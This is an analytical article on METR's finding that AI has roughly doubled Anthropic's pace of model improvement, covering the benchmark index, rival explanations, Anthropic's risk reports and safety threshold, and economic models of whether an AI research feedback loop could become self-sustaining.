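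*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), in which a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices about how to build the scale or which models to include. Those choices matter more. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried.

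To turn benchmark scores into an index, an analyst has to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, and a different assumption stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 29. If another assumption compressed the top of the scale so that the recent gain counted as only 20 points, progress would have sped up by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.9, even though the models' answers were the same. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so analysts cannot use the benchmark results to choose among them.

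"Twice as fast" therefore refers to index points. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as in the rule of thumb for Epoch AI's index, going from 15 to 30 points a year would raise time-horizon growth from 8-fold to 64-fold a year.

The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had estimated about 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with that model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October.

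When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny summarises two possible reasons that METR suggests. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would mean 1.9 overstates the speed-up. The second is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, so 1.4 would be too low.

The ratio also depends on the period METR used for comparison. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate was 18 points a year, the recent rate of 29 points a year would be about 1.6 times as fast.

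The AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR is less certain about progress on vaguer work. METR lists this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, but it also notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

Most of the METR team settled on a factor of about two after weighing the index against the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Some members disagreed, and METR says a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Lorica (2026) reviews these limitations in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and still considers the central finding significant. That seems fair because every version of the index METR tried is above 1, but the lowest is so close to 1 that the index alone cannot prove a large change.

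### Whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump

People had already argued about an acceleration in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

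Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but scored only about one point above the line, within the margin of error. Some observers took this as evidence that research had not sped up. They thought Mythos Preview was a single large step, perhaps because it belonged to a new and larger family of models, and that progress had otherwise continued as before. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score is little evidence of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

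The unreleased models provide a better test. If there was a one-off jump, later models should lie on a new line that is higher than the old one but no steeper. Mowshowitz says a one-off jump was a valid reading of the public models but no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit. However, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits METR's chart quite well. On that account, Anthropic did speed up, but by less than METR's main estimate, because part of the rise came from one unusually large step.

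The chart also has fewer independent data points than it seems to. Two unreleased models have the same dates as public models, and their scores differ from those models' scores by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the unreleased models confirm scores already on the chart but add little evidence about the trend.

### How METR gets from a faster pace to AI as the cause

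METR first checked whether Anthropic's training compute had begun to grow faster. Compute had been growing for years, and the earlier trend already reflected that growth, so compute could explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR is confident that Anthropic's compute growth did not speed up.

Many other things could have caused the speed-up, such as Anthropic hiring more researchers, finding better methods without AI's help or giving its staff more compute for experiments. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

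The interviews do suggest a plausible way AI could have made a difference. Another researcher said that coding one idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments did not seem worth running. With AI writing the code, staff now test many more ideas. Employees described AI mainly as an assistant. METR concluded that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

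This account explains how AI could speed up research but not by how much. For the size of the effect, METR had employees' own estimates from informal polls on the company's Slack, where they voted with emoji on how much more productive AI made them. In October, those using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

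Earlier surveys gave lower numbers. In March, research staff put the effect of Mythos Preview at about four. An earlier Anthropic system card reported a median of two among heavy users, according to *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread. wunan did not believe even that figure, because METR's first trial had shown that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR itself considers the 12-fold figure very weak evidence. Voting with an emoji takes little thought, and a more productive employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. The rule that Kwa uses, in which the pace of research is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power of 0.55, allows a rough comparison:

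12^0.55 ≈ 3.9.

If the employees were right and the rule held, research would be moving almost four times as fast, well above METR's estimate for model improvement. Under the rule, a 3.5-fold gain in productivity is enough to double the speed of research, so the employees may be overestimating their gains by a factor of about three, or the rule may not hold for gains this large.

METR says the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Evidence this loose would also be consistent with a considerably smaller or larger effect.

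METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Anthropic would then be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7).

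METR also believes that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began. The timing supports this, since by Anthropic's own index Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026, but 26% in August. AI can help a great deal without leading the work, but it was probably helping much less in October 2025 than a year later.

The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with METR's main fit, which has a single steeper slope from October 2025 onwards. If the pace was constant over that year while AI's contribution grew from modest to dominant, the other causes must have weakened about as fast as AI's help increased. That is possible, for example if Anthropic made a few large improvements to its training methods in late 2025 and then ran out of easy ones. But it is more natural to expect the trend to keep steepening as AI contributes more. METR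 mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, which would remove the difficulty, but the published index has too few models to confirm this.

### The possibility that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI

nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on AI agents having helped. It is based on Epoch AI's public index and appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong that began in 2024.

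Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the acceleration was at OpenAI. Its models improved fast enough to overtake everyone else's, so for a while its trend and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic's models did not improve any faster in 2024 than before.

Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and looks much like OpenAI's. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled within a short time, and its progress was fairly linear before and after. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, so after its rate doubled it was again the faster of the two, and it took the lead.

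Each company has doubled its speed once, whereas two separate accelerations of the whole industry should have the frontier now moving four times as fast as it did originally. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that both breaks may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning that trains models to reason. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of that time were too weak to help much.

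This explanation is simple and consistent with several of METR's caveats. It would explain why other causes mattered in late 2025 and why Anthropic's earlier progress looked slow. It might also help explain the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers. If that figure compares industry-wide trends, the earlier period already includes OpenAI's faster progress from late 2024, which makes the later rise look smaller.

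Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before the company's trend changed, so nostalgebraist's explanation can hold only if Anthropic used reinforcement learning on a small scale at first and on a large scale later. This is plausible, but the benchmark scores cannot confirm it.

METR's finding about training compute does not necessarily rule out nostalgebraist's explanation either. As Ord pointed out, reinforcement learning that starts small can grow tenfold and add little to the cost of training, so it could have expanded greatly at Anthropic without visibly accelerating the growth of total training compute. METR's finding counts against nostalgebraist's explanation only if it also holds for reinforcement learning alone.

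The two explanations do make different predictions, which the table sets out.

| Evidence | If reinforcement learning arrived late | If AI assistance is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute for reinforcement learning | Grows sharply shortly before the break in late 2025 | No special growth at that time |
| Efficiency of pretraining methods | Improves at the old rate | Improves faster, because AI helps with this research too |
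| Anthropic's trend after the break | Stays straight, and may flatten when reinforcement learning becomes expensive | Keeps getting steeper as AI does more of the work |
| OpenAI's trend in 2026 | No second break | A second break, if its agents help as much as Anthropic's |

Pretraining efficiency is probably the most informative of these, because more reinforcement learning would not by itself speed up pretraining research. METR had access to data on it and on compute for each kind of training, but the public has not seen the estimates of algorithmic progress. Because METR had seen evidence that could distinguish the explanations, its judgement that AI is now the main cause deserves some weight beyond what the public chart can support.

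Both explanations could also be partly right. Reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance may have kept it going as the first gains ran out. That would match METR's view that AI's share grew over time and explain why a single slope fits the whole year reasonably well. Public data cannot yet show how much each contributed.

### How Anthropic's own estimates rose during 2026

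Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess, among other things, whether its models could automate research so quickly that safety measures fail to keep up. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, based partly on a survey of employees about what the model could do.

METR reviewed this argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, in METR's view, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all the work.

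METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on material outsiders could not see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

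By August, Anthropic itself was saying in its new risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was also less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvement.

METR also read the less reassuring private version of the August report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates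 the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The next estimates came in system cards. Mowshowitz reports that the Claude Opus 5.5 card, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave an acceleration by a factor of at least 1.5. The table lists the main figures from August on.

| Source | Acceleration | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August, public version | Less than 2 | Effect of AI on research |
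| Same report, private version | Just below 2, possibly more | Effect of AI on research |
| System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate with that release |
| System card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 | Model improvement |
| METR, main index estimate | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Model improvement, including newer unreleased models |
| METR, all developers included | 1.4 | Model improvement |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3–3) | Model improvement on well-specified tasks |

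The figures measure different things, so they don't form a series. The August report's figure is for how much faster research went because of AI, whereas METR's index estimate compares the improvement of models before and after October 2025, whatever the cause. If METR is right that AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the speedup as the August report defines it would still be less than twofold.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is responsible, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

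In a filing with American regulators before selling shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed it. Her reading depends on the comparison period. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, but METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been slow for Anthropic. With a faster baseline, the acceleration would be less than twofold.

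METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, was more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Anthropic's response to METR

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, also oversees the company's safety policy. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

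The second reason is relevant to the dispute about causes. If the speed-up came mainly from giving staff better AI models, competitors would have little to copy, since every large laboratory already does this. McCandlish's concern makes more sense if Anthropic had found particular training methods or ways of using AI in research. He does not say which, and either would be worth hiding.

McCandlish did not challenge METR's estimate of the acceleration or offer a different one. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress, including where it stands against its safety policy. An analysis that separated pretraining from reinforcement learning, even roughly, would do more to show whether AI caused the acceleration than another estimate from the combined index.

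### What is known about other laboratories

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI says agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it has mostly published measures of how much its researchers use them. nostalgebraist reads Epoch AI's index as showing that OpenAI's models have improved at a roughly constant rate since 2024. If that is right, OpenAI's heavy use of agents in 2026 has not yet led to a visible second acceleration in its models' progress.

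However, public scores are a poor guide to the most recent months. Anthropic's acceleration became much clearer when METR added unreleased models, and OpenAI may have similar ones. AI assistance could also take months to affect a finished model, because researchers have to use it, find improvements and train a model that includes them.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress than the benchmarks do. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons had predicted. Naam says the gap between the forecasts and the internal data has been widening. He says he uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

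Naam's findings and METR's can both be true. METR measured how fast Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks were rising, while Naam looked at how much messy work other companies' models could finish. A laboratory could double its pace on benchmarks while making slower gains on the work its own researchers need done. This would limit how much the better scores help with the next round of research.

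Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule Kwa uses, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. METR's lower estimates are close to that range, but its central estimate is well above it.

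## Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace could stay at its new level or fall back. Suppose the efficiency of a laboratory's methods doubles every year, and then an AI assistant makes its researchers twice as effective. Efficiency now doubles every six months. That pace will hold if nothing else changes, or slow once the researchers have used up the easy ideas. For progress to keep accelerating, the better methods have to produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if this happens without growth in outside inputs.

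### A model of research done by AI

Economists often describe the contest between growing research effort and harder ideas with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work the same chips can do, and let R be the research effort. Then

dS/dt = c · R^λ · S^(1−β),

where c is a constant. λ measures the returns to extra effort. When λ = 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress, and when λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing by S gives the growth rate of efficiency:

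g = c · R^λ · S^(−β).

If R stays the same and β is positive, growth slows as S rises. A field that relies on people therefore has to keep adding researchers to maintain its growth rate.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate then varies as

S^(λ−β).

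Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. With β = 1, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 1.15 if λ = 1.2, and by 0.81 if λ = 0.7. After ten doublings, the growth rate would be four times its starting value if λ = 1.2, and an eighth of it if λ = 0.7.

The ratio r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past human research, before AI takes over the work.

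Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with imaginary AI systems that each write one research paper a month. At first the chips can run only one system. Each time the systems write enough papers to double their efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many systems.

| Systems running | Papers for the next doubling, if ideas get harder quickly | Months | Papers for the next doubling, if ideas get harder slowly | Months |
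|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The growing workforce cannot keep up if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (r is about 0.6), but it more than keeps up if each takes only 1.5 times as many (r is about 1.7). Taken literally, the second case implies infinitely many doublings within eight months.

Progress can be very fast even while it is slowing down. Forethought considers a case where software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still means a roughly 30-fold improvement in a little under a year. With r = 3, they would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

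In the model, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making each system more capable.

### Estimates of r from past research

Forethought's estimates of r come mostly from Epoch AI, which compared how fast software in several fields became more efficient with how fast research effort grew.

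| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in the use of data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, using data from 2012 to 2022 and the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. The 90% range for that estimate of r is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best case study does not establish that r is above 1. A preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models. The estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. Forethought divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

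Forethought then adjusted the estimates of r by judgement. Better training methods multiply with other improvements, such as better prompts and faster ways of running a model, which might double r. Efficiency measures also leave out new capabilities, which might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because researchers made all the past gains while their computing power was growing.

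Each adjustment is large enough to change the conclusion. If r for image recognition is 1.4 and fixed hardware halves it to 0.7, progress slows down. Either upward adjustment would bring it back to 1.4. The historical data are therefore consistent with both outcomes.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also fitted a model to AI research and, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes runaway growth less likely but doesn't rule it out, because ideas get harder to find in both of Forethought's examples. The outcome depends on how fast ideas get harder to find relative to the gain from extra effort.

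Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that models of the feedback loop assume too large a gain from extra AI researchers. In Forethought's illustration, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of papers, so λ = 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 1.4. Naam says the clearest experiments with large teams of agents show logarithmic gains or worse. With logarithmic gains, each doubling of the team adds only a fixed amount of progress, so λ would fall towards zero as the team grew, and the acceleration would end.

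Naam's evidence mostly concerns many agents working on the same hard problem. A laboratory also has thousands of separate problems, and Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of agents. He also acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like.

### How strong the loop is today

The condition r > 1 applies to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do much of the work. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and extra research effort produces better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

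(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is another way of measuring r. In Forethought's fully automated laboratory, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the other two links multiply to 1 and only r matters. When people still do much of the research, doubling efficiency less than doubles research effort. The loop can therefore be too weak to sustain itself today even if r is above 1.

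Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research is 1. To convert efficiency into capability, they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute. Each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

There is almost no direct evidence for the remaining link, from capability to research effort, so they calculate how strong it would have to be:

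1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each additional index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated in March 2026, the gain per point is

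4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9%. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely too high. The calculation also combines the index score of Opus 4.8 with a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but appear to be getting stronger. But this result is sensitive to the inputs. The next table shows the strength of the loop, which is the product of the three links and must reach 1 to sustain an acceleration. The rows use Cunningham and colleagues' choice of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain. The columns show how many times more productive AI has made researchers.

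| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength if AI doubles productivity | Loop strength if AI quadruples productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With the highest inputs, the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. But the table is based on research effort growing threefold a year, and growth may now be faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research and every number in the table should be lower. Two of the economists behind the calibration called it "very loose" and a first draft in a note for METR.

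Evidence that the loop is getting stronger is also thin. Cunningham and colleagues say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which is surely true but covers many years. Anthropic's polls provide a rough check on 2026. Employees' estimates of their own productivity gain rose from about fourfold in March to 12-fold in October, while the company's index, at its recent pace, rose by around 17 points. The estimated gain therefore grew by about 7% per index point, slightly less than the 9% for the earlier period. The polls don't show that the effect has grown, and they can't establish that it has weakened, because they used different questions and different groups of staff.

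Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish three kinds of data that would narrow the range:

- how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing
- how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models
- how much AI contributes directly, such as the share of technical advances it produces

They found no public data on how much laboratories spend running AI models for research. But that spending matters a great deal in their model, because it indicates how much of a laboratory's research effort comes from AI.

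### Why Naam puts the loop at a fifth to a tenth of the required strength

Naam estimates that the loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a strength between 0.1 and 0.2 today. The figures Cunningham and colleagues use give 0.56. Naam calls his calibration tentative and expects to revise it as better data appear.

His main reason for the low number is that diminishing returns reduce the gain at every step between running more AI and getting a better model. For example, according to Naam, token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

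Disagreement about how much AI has raised researchers' productivity could explain the whole gap between the two estimates. If AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive, the formula from Cunningham and colleagues would give the feedback loop a strength of 0.19, about five times too weak to sustain itself. If they were 1.3 times as productive, the strength would be 0.11, about nine times too weak. Naam's range therefore fits a lab where AI has raised research productivity by 30% to 60%.

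The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of productivity because it doesn't show whether AI helps researchers choose better experiments or learn more from each one. It also rises with OpenAI's computing power.

### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes two main reasons people doubt that a software feedback loop could become explosive. The first is that a laboratory's experiments would still need chips, even if AI could supply it with almost unlimited research labour. The second is that new algorithms may become too hard to find.

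The effect of a compute shortage depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more researchers can make up for fewer experiments, for example by thinking longer about which ones to run. If they are complements, extra researchers add little without extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows how much research output rises when labour increases and compute stays the same, assuming both inputs start out equally important.

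| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 |
| 1 (in between) | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 (needed in fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |

If σ is 0.5, adding labour can at most double output. An AI workforce would speed up research once, and any further gain would require more chips or cheaper experiments.

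In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of compute and labour. They found that compute was a substitute for labour when they counted it in the usual way, but a complement when they allowed for the growing size of the models that experiments have to resemble. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

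If laboratories spend a growing share of their budgets on compute, that can support either answer. If compute is getting cheaper, they seem to be replacing people with chips, which suggests that the two are substitutes. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, each experiment may be getting more expensive. Higher spending would then suggest that laboratories cannot easily do without these experiments, even as their price rises.

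Forethought argues that small experiments are often good enough. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work on prompts or software tools that need little compute. Above all, more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. If efficiency doubles and experiments stay the same size, the chips can run twice as many, so labour and experiments grow together and neither limits the other.

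However, researchers may have found so many improvements because each new generation of chips let them try methods at a scale nobody had tested. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show what might happen if compute stopped growing:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² however much the algorithms improve. They call this an extreme case, but it reflects the evidence that many past advances worked best in large models. They also offer a reply. Researchers may have developed methods for large models because they expected to have ever more compute. If it stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that work better in small ones.

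A randomised trial could give teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. Labour and compute are complements if doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot.

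### How revenue can strengthen the loop

Compute will probably not stay fixed in practice, because better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. The larger model from Cunningham and colleagues adds the strength of the research loop to the strengths of the loops that run through revenue. A research loop with a strength of 0.6 would be too weak to sustain itself alone, but revenue loops that add 0.5 would bring the total to 1.1, above the threshold of 1.

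*Iron Makes Iron*, a 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions the objection that spending on compute seems to drive the growth in Anthropic's capabilities and is rising even faster than they are. METR found that compute growth did not speed up, so compute is unlikely to explain the recent acceleration. But it could still account for much of the progress that was already under way, and a feedback loop that depends on compute would weaken if spending slowed.

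Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the research loop. Companies can install new software much faster than they can raise money and build data centres. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

### The time it takes to train each generation

The simple model assumes that every improvement immediately makes the AI researchers more efficient. But some improvements take effect only after the lab has trained a new AI model, which can take months. Forethought calls the time it takes to complete one loop the "generation time".

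Suppose each generation takes three months and is twice as capable as the last. Capability then grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. If each generation brings a larger proportional improvement than the one before, growth is faster than exponential. But capability could become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrank towards zero, because a system with a fixed generation time can complete only a finite number of generations by then.

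A company has some control over this. Forethought suggests that if training becomes 30 times more efficient, the company could use part of the gain to make each run three times shorter and the remaining tenfold gain to build a more powerful model. A two-month run would then take about 20 days. Companies would have a strong reason to do this if models were becoming outdated within weeks. They could also improve existing models with better tools and prompts, and with short rounds of extra training.

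These replies weaken the objection without removing it. If some part of training or testing always takes at least a few weeks, the pace will eventually level off at one generation every few weeks. That would rule out the mathematical singularity but still allow very rapid change.

### Shortages of data

Better algorithms may also fail to produce better models if the right training data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress can happen only once. After a laboratory removes the poor material from its training text, it can't gain much by filtering it again.

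AI can produce some of its own training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why this works well in mathematics and coding. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a model can generate many problems and solutions, and the developer can train the next model on those that pass. Companies also build virtual environments for reinforcement learning, the method that let Google DeepMind's AlphaZero master chess in four hours of training.

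Few kinds of work have rules as clear as those of chess. For tasks that no program can score, a model needs examples from people or experience in the real world, and both are slow to collect. A model that could learn from far fewer examples would overcome this limit, but building one will probably take a new approach to AI, according to Transformer. Because programs can test code, the data shortage is a weaker reason to doubt faster progress in coding than in AI generally.

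### Gains that stay narrow

AI might also improve quickly at some parts of its own development while the other parts limit overall progress. Faster coding, for example, does little for a project that spends most of its time waiting on experiments. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the training compute, the whole run can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to help with the remaining work.

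Some processes are also close to their limits. Software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. AI agents tend to be most useful for this kind of optimisation because a program can measure the result.

A feedback loop could continue for a long time without making AI much better at most jobs, because it requires only the abilities that help improve algorithms. Reed (2026) argues on similar grounds in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all domains. An AI system could become extremely good at raising benchmark scores and writing training code without learning to run a company or care for a patient.

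One reply is that AI research may suit AI's strengths. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which models have recently excelled, where a persistent worker can find many easy results that others have overlooked. Narrow progress could also carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is only trying to improve benchmark scores but discovers a way for models to learn from very little data after release, which would help with almost any job.

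Whether AI research resembles mathematics depends on how much of it has results that a program can check. Agents have done well at improving training code and correcting unwanted behaviour with a score to guide them, but they failed at the two open-ended research questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave them. If advances in AI mostly come from work that agents can already check, a feedback loop limited to that work could advance AI considerably. If they depend on choosing good questions and recognising when an approach has failed, agents' weakness at these tasks would slow AI research as well as progress in other fields.
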